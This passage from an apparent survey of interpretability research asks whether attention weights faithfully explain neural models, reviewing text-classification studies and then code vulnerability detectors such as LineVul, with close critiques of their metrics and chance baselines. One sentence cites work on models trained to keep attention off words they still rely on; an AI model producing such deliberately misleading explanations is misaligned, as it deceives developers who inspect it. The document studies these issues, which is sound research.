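Jain and Wallace also asked whether different attention weights would have produced a different prediction. In one negative film review, the classifier put its highest weight on "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

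To find such alternatives systematically, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of about 0.69, and the search often came close to it. Detecting diabetes in discharge summaries was one exception. A few words reveal the diagnosis, and taking attention away from them did change a positive prediction.

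In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They objected that a prediction can have several valid explanations, so finding another one doesn't refute the first. They also pointed out that Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each document, so no trained model had produced them. The model combines an average of 179 words into one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

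A fairer opponent, in their view, was a complete model that produced different attention by itself. They trained one for each dataset with the loss

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where TVD is the distance between the predictions of the new model a and the original model b, KL is the divergence between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the difference in attention counts. The new models matched the originals' F1 scores closely on all four datasets, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence above 0.4. So alternative attention exists even under the stricter rules, though it was less extreme than what Jain and Wallace had found.

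Some of the datasets were poor test cases. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced all attention weights to be equal, F1 on a news-topic task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the classifier hardly needed attention there. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points. For discharge summaries without diabetes, attention already varied widely between these copies, which makes the alternatives found by Jain and Wallace less striking.

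Their main evidence in favour of attention came from a simple network that processed each word without its context. They gave this network attention weights from various sources and measured its F1 score:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
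| Copied from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Copied from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than the adversary's on three of the four datasets, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention learns something meaningful about the link between words and labels. That conclusion is about the task, and only indirectly about the BiLSTM. On IMDb, the adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original model's 0.902, although its weights helped the simple network little. A BiLSTM can evidently classify reviews well even when its attention weights are a poor guide to which words are informative.

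Training can also make attention misleading. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes models trained to keep their attention away from chosen words. Bastings and Filippova (2020) note in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that these models still demonstrably relied on those words.

How easily attention can change without affecting the output seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the trained-adversary method failed to produce different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Bastings and Filippova cite findings that equal attention weights substantially damage a translation model, while random weights barely affect text classification. Defect detection is a classification task, so it resembles the cases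 where attention was easiest to change. None of these experiments covered code completion.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

Serrano and Smith warned that their results might not hold for self-attention or for several heads in parallel. Jain and Wallace tested the dot-product attention that transformers use and got similar results, but still on top of a BiLSTM. Changing one head's attention weights in a transformer leaves the residual connection and many other heads in place, so the substitution experiments don't apply directly. The mixing problem still applies, because every transformer layer mixes information between positions again.

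Abnar and Zuidema measured how much this matters, and whether attention rollout, which multiplies the attention tables of successive layers, corrects it. They trained a small transformer encoder with six layers and eight heads to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the model should rely on "key" and not on "cabinets". It was right 96% of the time. They then replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and correlated the effect on the output with the attention scores at the readout position, over 2,000 sentences:

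| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

In the last layer, rollout is far better than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer, where each vector still represents one word, does almost as well as rollout through all six layers. Attention flow, a slower alternative that treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow, also reached about 0.70.

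The advantage of rollout and flow over raw attention nearly disappeared in a pretrained model. On 100 film-review sentences, Abnar and Zuidema compared attention in the last layer of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with the model's gradients. The correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout had correlated with gradients at 0.54 in the small encoder, so switching to gradients as the comparison explains only part of the drop. The DistilBERT result is more relevant to defect detection than the small encoder's because CodeBERT is also pretrained and fine-tuned, but 100 sentences are weak evidence.

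*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticizes Abnar and Zuidema for evaluating rollout without a benchmark whose relevance labels are independent of the network, and for comparing it only with raw attention. The first is not a defect in a test of faithfulness, because faithfulness depends on what this particular network used. The second is more serious. Their results show that rollout can improve on attention weights, but not that it is better than gradients or any other attribution method.

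Bastings and Filippova thought this effort was misdirected because input saliency methods, such as gradient times input, integrated gradients and deletion, are designed to show which input tokens mattered to a prediction. That is usually what people who display attention want to know, and their intended user is usually a developer, who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods usually follow the whole path from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one step along it. Convenience hardly justifies using attention either, because a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Researchers even check attention against gradients, which raises the question of why they don't just use the gradients.

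Bastings and Filippova's argument depends on the goal, and they accept attention as a subject of study for anyone who wants to know what the attention heads do. They don't show that any particular saliency method is faithful, and they list known faults of these methods, including that deleting tokens creates unnatural inputs and that a list of scores can't show how tokens interact.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concluded that neither side of the debate had definitive theoretical support. Kadem and Zheng describe a shift in method, from looking at attention patterns to switching off whole heads and measuring the loss.

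### Moving attention in decoder models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) extended the question to models that generate text. They used GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Attention in such models falls steeply with distance, and earlier research had suggested that articles, prepositions and punctuation help carry context forward. To test whether more attention to these tokens would help, Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the tokens' raw attention scores before the softmax in every layer and head.

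With the largest constant, the average weight on these tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-1B. The paper reports these changes as increases of 16% and 24%, which are relative to a small initial weight. The researchers confirmed the increases only at a distance of five tokens but drew conclusions for distances of up to 90.

GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. LLaMA-3B got worse by up to 5 percentage points, but that result comes from only two random seeds. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse beyond that, so the net effect was about zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does and doesn't determine it.

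The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it tested whether extra attention to one class of tokens *improves* the model, whereas faithfulness concerns whether the output *changes*. The net improvement can be zero even if many predictions get better and others get worse, and OPT-1.3B had significant changes in both directions. The methods section also doesn't explain how the intervention experiment scored predictions. It defines "degradation" only as the fall in attention with distance.

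A retrieval test in the same paper is weaker evidence than Dangal and Shakya suggest. The model read four facts about invented names, separated by filler text, and then had to rank the right name above the other three. With the target fact 80 tokens back, GPT-2 succeeded in 10% of trials, LLaMA-1B in 58.5% and OPT-1.3B in 84%. Dangal and Shakya say that OPT-1.3B's lead over LLaMA-1B is the opposite of what attention decay would predict. Yet at that distance attention had fallen by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in LLaMA-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B, so the models that lost less attention did better. These results don't count against decay as the cause, though a comparison of three models of different sizes can't establish it.

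Adding tokens had a clearer effect than redirecting attention. In GPT-2, a comma inserted at a likely clause boundary reduced the probability of a target word 80 tokens away by 0.007, while a random content word inserted elsewhere reduced it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya infer that such tokens affect predictions through the information in their vectors, which fits the distinction between weights and values in the worked example. The commas and random words were inserted at different positions, so position may explain some of the difference.

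### Similar attention, different reasons

If attention showed what a model relies on, two models with the same attention pattern should respond alike when part of the input is deleted. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Surrogate Fidelity* with 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. They deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in log-odds, the difference between the logits for the two answers. They compared models using r², the share of the variation in one set of scores that a linear fit to the other set explains.

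Across pairs of five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, average attention agreed closely (median r² of 0.904), but the effects of deletion agreed much less (median of 0.399). One model's average attention predicted almost nothing about another model's deletion effects (0.005), and attention rollout did no better (0.003).

Rollout was also nearly unrelated to the simpler attention scores. Its r² with average or maximum attention was at most 0.054, while the r² between those two ranged from 0.67 to 0.96. A heat map described only as "attention" could therefore look very different depending on how someone combined the layers and heads.

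The figure of 0.005 compares one model's attention with the effects of deletions in another, so it limits how faithful attention can be within a model but doesn't measure it directly. If the two models' attention scores share an r² of 0.904, and the first model's attention predicts the second model's deletion effects with an r² of 0.005, then the second model's own attention can predict those effects with an r² of at most about 0.14.

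Even that limit may make attention look less faithful than it is, because deletion effects can be positive or negative, while attention weights are never negative. If a model gave high weight to one sentence that strongly supports "yes" and another that strongly supports "no", the correlation would be poor even if both sentences were decisive. Jain and Wallace avoided this by measuring only the size of the change.

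### Attention that predicts deletion

*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) got much better results from attention in models that answer questions about video, audio and illustrated documents. It divides the input into units, such as a passage, an image or one second of sound. In the default version, which requires no training, a unit's score is the total attention it receives while the model writes its answer, averaged over all heads in the last third of the layers.

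OmniTrace tested its scores by hiding the top-ranked units and measuring how much more the probability of the model's own answer dropped than when the same number of random units were hidden. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, this extra drop was 77 to 96% of what leave-one-out achieved. Leave-one-out needed 16 to 41 additional runs per question, and OmniTrace needed none.

Several choices of method help explain why this result differs so much from that of Chlenski and colleagues. Yan and colleagues compared each model's attention with the effects of deletions in the same model, and they measured the loss of support for one answer instead of the signed difference in support between two. They also scored only the source material, not the question or the system prompt, which probably excludes most *attention sinks*, tokens such as the first one in the input that receive a lot of attention but pass on little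 information.

The default setting failed in one case, achieving only about a quarter of the effect of leave-one-out on documents in another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5. An optional trained version raised this to 96%. For each training question, this version hides 32 random halves of the units, one at a time, and measures how the probability changes. It then fits one weight per attention head so that the combined attention predicts those changes. In MiniCPM-o, four fifths of the fitted weight lay outside the late layers that the default uses. In Qwen2.5-Omni, about half of the head weights were negative, so more attention from those heads counted against a unit.

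The trained version is a constructive answer to the critics because it uses interventions to determine which heads are informative. But it also supports much of their case, since its scores are predictions of deletion effects made from attention, and every new model needs its own deletion data. Yan and colleagues ran no tests on code, and a single passage or image is a far larger unit than the tokens and lines that matter to a programmer.

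The methods again ranked differently on agreement with people than on effect on the model's answers. On documents, the default version of OmniTrace agreed better than leave-one-out with the passages that people had marked as evidence. It ranked a marked unit above an unmarked one with probability 0.83, compared with 0.72 for leave-one-out. But leave-one-out had the larger effect on the model's answers, much as LIME did in the film-review test of DeYoung and colleagues.

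### How code researchers took sides

*Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2026) rejects attention as an unreliable explanation for models that complete code or write tests. It doesn't test attention in a code model, but cites experiments by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith, which used ordinary text and non-transformer networks.

Their alternative, greedy rationalization, starts from an empty context and repeatedly adds the token that most increases the probability of the model's prediction, until the selected tokens are enough to preserve that prediction. Khati and colleagues consider these explanations faithful by design, and the explanations do meet a form of sufficiency. But an ordinary model behaves erratically when most of its input is missing, so the researchers first fine-tuned the model on inputs with randomly dropped tokens.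 The explanations are therefore faithful to the fine-tuned model and may not apply to the original one.

Other code researchers support attention mainly by using it. LineVul uses first-layer attention to flag suspicious lines, and TokenScope displays attention while a model writes code. Wiegreffe and Pinter give the best argument for such tools, which is that attention weights are part of the model's computation and training shaped them along with the rest of the model. But this doesn't mean the weights rank tokens by influence, as the semicolon in the worked example shows. Abnar and Zuidema's results give some support to LineVul's choice of layer, since first-layer attention in their small encoder matched the effects of replacing words almost as well as rollout did.

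Rahman and Sharmin took a middle course with CodeBERT when they weighted propagated attention by integrated gradients.

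## Comparing scores with the lines known to be vulnerable

Version control records which lines programmers changed to fix a security flaw, so researchers can compare a detector's heat map with those lines. This comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness, but several studies have used it to decide which attribution method explains a detector best, or whether detectors understand the bugs they find.

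### Where the labels come from

Most of these studies use Big-Vul, a dataset of 188,636 C and C++ functions, of which 10,900 are vulnerable. *LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) reports that in the median vulnerable function, 7% of the lines are labelled vulnerable. For the middle half of the vulnerable functions, this share ranges from 2.5% to 20%.

The lines that a fix changes are an imperfect guide to where the flaw is. *Hunting for Truth*, by Ganz, Rall and colleagues, gives the example of `xmlStrncat`, a function in the XML library Libxml2 that joins two strings. A very long string makes a length counter in another function overflow and become negative. `xmlStrncat` then reserves too little memory, and a call to `memcpy` writes past the end of it. The official fix added two lines that check for a negative length. The cause, the crash and the repair are in three different places.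 A common rule, which Rahman and Sharmin also follow, labels the lines that a fix removed or altered, so it would label nothing in `xmlStrncat`, where the fix only added lines.

Some vulnerability labels have nothing to do with a flaw. In *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction*, Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski deleted all comments from Big-Vul and dropped every vulnerable function that no longer differed from its repaired version. This left 7,716 of the 10,900 vulnerable functions. In the other 29%, the fix had changed only comments.

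Input length is another problem because CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens. Al Debeyan and colleagues found that 69% of the vulnerable lines in Big-Vul come after that point. No attribution method can score these lines because the model never receives them.

### Three measures and their chance levels

*Top-10 accuracy* is the share of vulnerable functions in which at least one vulnerable line is among the ten highest-scoring lines. *Initial false alarm* is the number of harmless lines a reviewer working down the ranking reads before the first vulnerable one, so lower is better. *Intersection over union* compares two sets, such as the highlighted tokens and the labelled tokens, by dividing the number of items in both sets by the number in at least one.

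A random ranking can do surprisingly well on top-10 accuracy. If a function has L lines, m of them vulnerable, the chance that a random top ten contains a vulnerable line is

1 − C(L − m, 10) / C(L, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 43 lines and three vulnerable ones, which is the median share of 7%, the result is 0.56. It is 0.25 for one vulnerable line in 40 and 0.92 for eight in 40. In functions of ten lines or fewer, every ranking succeeds, and about 17% of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions have fewer than ten. The expected initial false alarm is (L − m)/(m + 1), or 10 for the 43-line function.

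For intersection over union, suppose that a share p of the tokens carries a label and that a method highlights the same number of tokens at random. The two sets then have about p² of all tokens in common and cover 2p − p² between them, so the expected overlap is

p / (2 − p)

This is 5% when a tenth of the tokens carry a label, 11% for a fifth and 20% for a third.

### Attention against gradients in LineVul

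LineVul, a CodeBERT model fine-tuned on Big-Vul, achieved an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.35 for the best earlier detector. For each function it correctly flags, LineVul adds up the attention scores of the tokens in each line and ranks the lines by their totals. Fu and Tantithamthavorn write that they combined the attention of all 12 layers, but Pintore and colleagues report that LineVul uses only the first layer. CodeBERT also has 12 heads per layer, which may explain the discrepancy.

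Fu and Tantithamthavorn compared attention with five gradient-based methods on the same detector, and with CppCheck, which searches C code for known error patterns. The *LineVul Replication Package* contains the full results. The last row is calculated for the 43-line function above.

| Method | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Top-10 | Mean initial false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 4.56 |
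| Integrated gradients | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 8.31 |
| Plain gradient (saliency) | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 6.93 |
| DeepLift | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 6.27 |
| DeepLiftSHAP | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 6.26 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 7.82 |
| CppCheck | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 21.6 |
| Random order, 3 of 43 lines vulnerable | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 10 |

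Attention came first on every measure and reduced the amount of code a reviewer would have to read. Fu and Tantithamthavorn sorted the flagged functions by predicted probability and the lines within them by score. To find 20% of the vulnerable lines, a reviewer would need to read 0.75% of the test set with attention and 1.06% with integrated gradients. Much of this saving comes from the detector, whose predictions determine which functions the reviewer reads first.

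The gradient methods' top-k accuracies are close to those of the random order. The chance level depends on how long the functions are and how many lines the fixes changed, so a single function can't represent the dataset. Still, these accuracies are little evidence that gradients locate the vulnerable lines much better than chance. Even attention ranks a vulnerable line first in only one function out of ten.

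Fu and Tantithamthavorn didn't include a random ranking or, more importantly, a ranking by line length. If a head spread its attention evenly, every token would receive the same total weight, and a line's score would be proportional to its number of tokens. If fixes tend to affect long lines, summed attention would find those lines without using anything the model learned. Integrated gradients would benefit less, because its positive and negative scores partly cancel in a long line. Some of attention's lead could therefore come from line length.

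The paper's figures for attention are also inconsistent. The median initial false alarm is 1, which would mean that at least half of the functions had a vulnerable line in first or second place, but the top-3 accuracy is only 0.31. The two measures must differ in some way that the definitions don't show, so the ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the exact values.

Fu and Tantithamthavorn conclude that researchers should use attention to make transformers more explainable. They reason that the tokens that contribute most to a prediction are likely to be the vulnerable ones. That would hold if the detector made its predictions for the right reasons, but the experiment didn't test whether it did. The results do support the more practical claim that attention can help a reviewer find suspicious lines. *Attention Is All You Need for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Localization*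 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) continues work on this use with larger models.

### Combining attention with gradients

Rahman and Sharmin used the same two measures in a student project. They fine-tuned CodeBERT on functions from Devign and Big-Vul combined, then tested four attribution methods on 865 vulnerable functions. One of the four was their own method, which weights a rollout-like attention chain by integrated gradients.

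| Method | Top-10 accuracy | Initial false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 56.19% | 9.43 |
| DeepLift | 62.81% | 9.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 63.09% | 8.98 |
| Attention chain × integrated gradients | 65.66% | 8.25 |

The combined method's lead over integrated gradients is about 22 functions. Rahman and Sharmin report a single training run and no significance test, so a different random seed might have reversed the order. They also didn't test raw attention or the attention chain by itself, so their results can't show how much either part of the method contributes, or whether the chain is better than the simple sum in LineVul.

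Integrated gradients reached 63% top-10 accuracy in Rahman and Sharmin's study but 53% in LineVul, and it ranked above the plain gradient in the first study and below it in the second. The studies used different functions, and Rahman and Sharmin averaged the token scores within a line, while Fu and Tantithamthavorn added them. The 10-point difference between the studies is four times the lead of the combined method, so small gaps in top-10 accuracy are weak evidence of which method is better in general.

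### Overlap with risky operations

Steenhoek and colleagues compared tokens instead of lines, and labelled them without using fixes. They marked *potentially vulnerable statements*, operations where a particular kind of bug can occur. Examples are calls to `strcpy`, pointer accesses, additions, divisions, and calls to `malloc`, which can lead to memory leaks. Most of these operations are harmless in any given function, but a detector that ignores them all can hardly be reasoning about memory errors. For each function, they selected as many top-scoring tokens as there were marked tokens and computed the intersection over union of the two sets.

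They tested four pretrained code models, CodeBERT, LineVul, UniXcoder and CodeT5, on four datasets. They averaged the overlaps of four attribution methods: plain gradients, gradient times input, DeepLift and SHAP, which estimates each token's average contribution across many combinations of tokens. The medians were between 10% and 20%, as they were for attention. Some individual attention heads had much higher overlaps, up to 40% on Big-Vul and 50% on D2A, a dataset that its makers labelled with the help of the static analyser Infer.

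When both sets are the same size, an overlap of 10% means that 18% of the selected tokens were marked, and an overlap of 20% means that 33% were. Under the chance formula, these medians are better than chance only if the marked operations cover less than 18 to 33% of the code, depending on the median.

Steenhoek and colleagues don't report this share, but it may well be that high. Vulnerable functions contained an average of 86 to 146 marked statements, depending on the dataset. With only 100 marked tokens in a function of 500, the chance overlap would be 11%. It could be higher because most statements have several tokens, or lower because statements can overlap and some functions are much longer than 500 tokens. So the typical detector may have had no preference for risky operations.

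The best heads had an overlap of 50%, which means that two thirds of the tokens they selected were marked. That is hard to get by chance. But the list of risky operations includes common symbols such as `+` and `->`, so a head that mainly followed these symbols could score well even if its attention had no relation to bugs. A head can also attend to a token without affecting the model's verdict.

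For D2A, Steenhoek and colleagues had a more precise reference, the *buggy paths* that Infer reports, which are sequences of statements that lead to an error. Infer's reports also determined the dataset's labels, so learning these paths should help a model trained on D2A predict the labels. The median overlap was still 5% or less for every model. If a path covered a tenth of the code, the overlap expected by chance would be about 5%. The scoring may have been too strict, because functions had 5.29 overlapping paths on average and the researchers scored each path separately. A model that relied entirely on one path would have scored poorly on the others.

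In a second experiment, they copied the risky statements to the start of the input and trained the models again. This improved F1 in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The mean overlap rose by 36 to 111% for attribution tools and by 51 to 232% for attention. They consider this strong evidence that the models learned to use the statements. But they also counted the copied tokens as marked, which raises the overlap expected by chance. If 80 of a function's 400 tokens are marked, then 160 of 480 are marked after copying, and the chance overlap rises from 11% to 20%, an 80% increase, even if the model hasn't changed. Only the larger increases clearly exceed this effect.

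### Alignment scores near 0.1

Pintore and colleagues designed a measure that uses the scores themselves instead of a ranking. They add up the token scores in each line and rescale the totals to lie between 0 and 1. If r is a line's rescaled score and g is its label, 1 for vulnerable and 0 for harmless, then

alignment = Σ min(r, g) / Σ max(r, g)

with both sums running over all lines of the function. This is a version of intersection over union for graded scores. A vulnerable function that the detector misses gets an alignment of 0.

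CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small were fine-tuned on several datasets and all tested on Big-Vul. The table shows the average alignment for four attribution methods.

| Trained on | Model | F1 | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Big-Vul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
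| Big-Vul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |

Two detectors have an F1 above 0.9 but an alignment of only about 0.1, and Pintore and colleagues conclude that they mostly base their correct verdicts on harmless lines. First-layer attention matched the labels best for all three models trained on Big-Vul, in line with the results for LineVul.

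However, a heat map can rank the vulnerable line first and still have an alignment near 0.1, no higher than the averages in the table. In one function with a single vulnerable line, a call to `strcpy`, the alignment was 0.042, and the scores of the harmless lines added up to 7.39. If the vulnerable line had received the maximum score of 1, the alignment would still have been only 1/8.39, or 0.12.

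Random scores would align with the vulnerable lines about as well. If every line had a random score between 0 and 1, the expected alignment in a long function would be roughly p/(1 + p), where p is the share of vulnerable lines. This gives 0.07 at the median share of 7%, 0.02 at the lower quartile and 0.17 at the upper quartile. The reported averages are in the middle of this range.

The models trained on Devign provide further evidence that the measure isn't very informative. About 5.6% of the test functions are vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 of roughly 0.11. The Devign models score 0.10 to 0.13, which is hardly better, yet their alignment is about the same as that of detectors with an F1 above 0.9.

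Pintore and colleagues also trained the models on PrimeVul, a more carefully labelled dataset. LineVul didn't learn the task, and the other two models had alignments of about 0.01 or less. CodeBERT's alignment for first-layer attention is puzzling because the paper's table lists it as only 0.00004. The model's F1 of 0.17 means it detected at least 9% of the vulnerable functions, and an alignment of 0.1 in those and 0 in the rest would give an average of about 0.009. Either the model's heat maps missed the vulnerable lines almost completely, or there is an error in the calculation.

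The printed formulas also contain mistakes. The attention formula sums over the wrong index, so if the program followed it literally, the heat map would show only line length. The integrated gradients formula omits the factor (x − x′), so its scores wouldn't satisfy completeness.

Correcting the attention formula wouldn't remove the effect of line length, because adding up the weights that a line's tokens receive, as LineVul does, still favors long lines. Pintore and colleagues repeated their analysis with absolute token scores and got similar results, but they didn't try averaging within lines. Comparing these results with scores based on line length alone would show how much of the alignment with vulnerable lines reflects the detector.

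### Bad explanation or bad detector?

Fu and Tantithamthavorn attribute differences in accuracy to the explanation methods, while Pintore and colleagues, and Steenhoek and colleagues, attribute low overlap mainly to the detectors. But comparing scores with labels can't show whether the explanation or the detector is at fault.

Pintore and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest first choosing a method using separate tests of attribution quality. Steenhoek and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by combining several methods. If all of them show low overlap, a flaw in any one method is less likely to be the cause. But several methods can share a weakness, and the low scores could also come from the labels or the measure.

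There is independent reason to suspect the LineVul detector. Steenhoek and colleagues replaced all the whitespace between tokens with single spaces, which almost never changes what a C program does. LineVul's F1 on Big-Vul was then 0.39, compared with the 0.91 that Fu and Tantithamthavorn reported. CodeBERT, which has the same architecture, scored 0.41 in this experiment and 0.40 in tests by Pintore and colleagues. Steenhoek and colleagues retrained the models, so other differences may have contributed, but LineVul's high score probably depends on the layout of the code.

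If LineVul relies on indentation and line breaks, a faithful heat map would highlight them and score badly on top-10 accuracy. Attention's lead over integrated gradients would then not be evidence that attention is more faithful. A method could even score higher by failing to highlight what the detector relies on.

Al Debeyan and colleagues assumed that the explanations were right and used them to repair the data. They applied integrated gradients to the 937 vulnerable functions that LineVul detected correctly, and counted a line as used if its token scores summed to a positive number. By this criterion, LineVul used 62% of the vulnerable lines. It also used at least one comment in 39% of the functions.

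If the signs were random, about half of all lines would have a positive sum, so 62% is not far above chance. The natural comparison would be the share for harmless lines, which the paper doesn't report. The 62% also counts lines rather than predictions, so it doesn't support Al Debeyan and colleagues' statement that 38% of the predictions ignored the flaw.

The comments are more informative because they can't make a program vulnerable. After the researchers removed them and added repaired functions to the data as harmless examples, F1 rose from 0.92 to 0.96 and the share of vulnerable lines used rose to 68%. These changes affected the test functions and their labels as well as the training data, so the improvement could come from a better detector, an easier test or cleaner labels.

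### Crashes as better ground truth

Ganz and colleagues replaced the labels with evidence from running programs. A *fuzzer* runs a program on many automatically varied inputs and records which ones make it crash. They used a directed fuzzer, which steers these inputs towards chosen lines, in this case the ten highest-scoring lines of each vulnerable function. If those lines are related to a real flaw, the fuzzer should find crashes quickly, and the program should execute the lines shortly before crashing.

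They applied this to old versions of three open-source programs with known vulnerabilities. Each fuzzing run lasted an hour, and they repeated the experiments five times. When they replayed the crashes, they measured how many of the highlighted lines the program had executed, and how long it took to get from those lines to the crash. Unlike most of the studies above, this one included random lines from the vulnerable functions as a baseline.

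| Source of the highlighted lines | Lines executed before the crash | Distance to the crash (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Random lines | 8.21% | 0.124 |
| LineVul's attention | 9.97% | 0.084 |
| GradCAM | 9.26% | 0.097 |
| PGExplainer | 10.04% | 0.088 |
| VulDeeLocator's attention | 10.54% | 0.094 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.06% | 0.077 |
| GNNExplainer | 15.48% | 0.084 |

LineVul's attention was only slightly better than chance at finding lines on the path to a crash, though the lines it found were closer to the crash. The fuzzer's rate of finding crashes rose faster with LineVul's lines than with random ones in two of the programs, and slightly more slowly in Libxml2. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did better on both measures in the table. GNNExplainer, which looks for the part of a code graph enough to preserve the prediction, had by far the most lines on the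 crash path.

Ganz and colleagues applied SmoothGrad, GNNExplainer and the other two methods that are separate from the detector to detectors that process code as a graph. They used attention only for LineVul and VulDeeLocator, which have it built in. Each result in the table is therefore for a detector paired with an explanation method, and a poor result could come from either one. The results don't show that gradients explain LineVul better than attention does.

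Fuzzing also can't assess flaws that don't cause a crash, such as many leaks of confidential data, or code that the fuzzer doesn't reach within the hour. A crash near a highlighted line may come from an unrelated bug. But a crash proves that something is wrong, whereas a changed line may be only a comment.

Ganz and colleagues then deleted the ten highest-scoring lines and measured how much the detectors' accuracy fell. By this test, the detectors with built-in attention did up to 400% better than the separate methods, and LineVul did better than VulDeeLocator. Ganz and colleagues see this as a flaw in the deletion test. They compare it to an image classifier that recognises boats by the surrounding water. Deleting the water would change the classifier's output, so an explanation that highlights water would score well on the test, even though water isn't part of a boat.

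A faithful explanation should still highlight the water, because the classifier used it. Similarly, LineVul's attention seems to mark lines that LineVul needs but that have little to do with the crash, so the problem is more likely in the detector than in the explanation. However, lines with high total attention also tend to be long, so deleting ten of them removes more code than deleting ten average lines, and this may account for part of LineVul's loss of accuracy.

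## Comparing scores with syntax and with where programmers look

Labelled bug lines exist only for defects, so for models that summarize, write or repair code, researchers have compared attributions with the code's syntax and with where programmers look.

### Syntax trees

A parser turns a program into an *abstract syntax tree*, in which every construct is a node and its parts are that node's children. For example, all the tokens in `if exit_code is not None` belong to the branch for the `if` statement.

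Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, tested whether attention links tokens that are close together in the syntax tree. They used CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a variant also trained on data flow between variables. For each head, they took all attention weights above 0.3 in 5,000 code snippets and computed the share that connected two tokens with the same parent. They left out the special markers that open the input and separate its parts, and they didn't count neighbouring tokens as related.

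CodeBERT's best head, in layer 11, reached 67.25%, and GraphCodeBERT's, in layer 12, reached 59%. Wan and colleagues conclude that attention aligns strongly with syntax, especially in the deeper layers. But each figure is for the best of 144 heads, and they give no rate for random pairs of tokens. The threshold also restricts the test to concentrated attention. A position's weights add up to 1, so at most three can exceed 0.3, and a head that spreads its attention evenly contributes little to the test.

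The vectors contain syntax too. Wan and colleagues trained a linear map to predict the distance between two tokens in the tree from their vectors. In layer 5 of CodeBERT, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the true distances. The correlation was already 0.60 for the vectors that enter the first layer, before any head has moved information.

In *Naturalness of Attention*, Saad and Sharma (2023) repeated the attention test on CodeBERT and added norm-weighted attention, which also takes the length of the vectors into account. The table shows how closely the best head in each of several layers agrees with the syntax tree for Python code.

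| Layer | Attention weights | Norm-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 34.0% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 34.7% | 63.9% |
| 7 | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| 12 | 37.4% | 48.1% |

The paper gives two contradictory pairs of figures for layer 10. The norms are higher in one pair (59.5% versus 57%), and the weights are higher in the other (67.8% versus 66.6%). The second pair may belong to layer 11, where Wan and colleagues found their best head.

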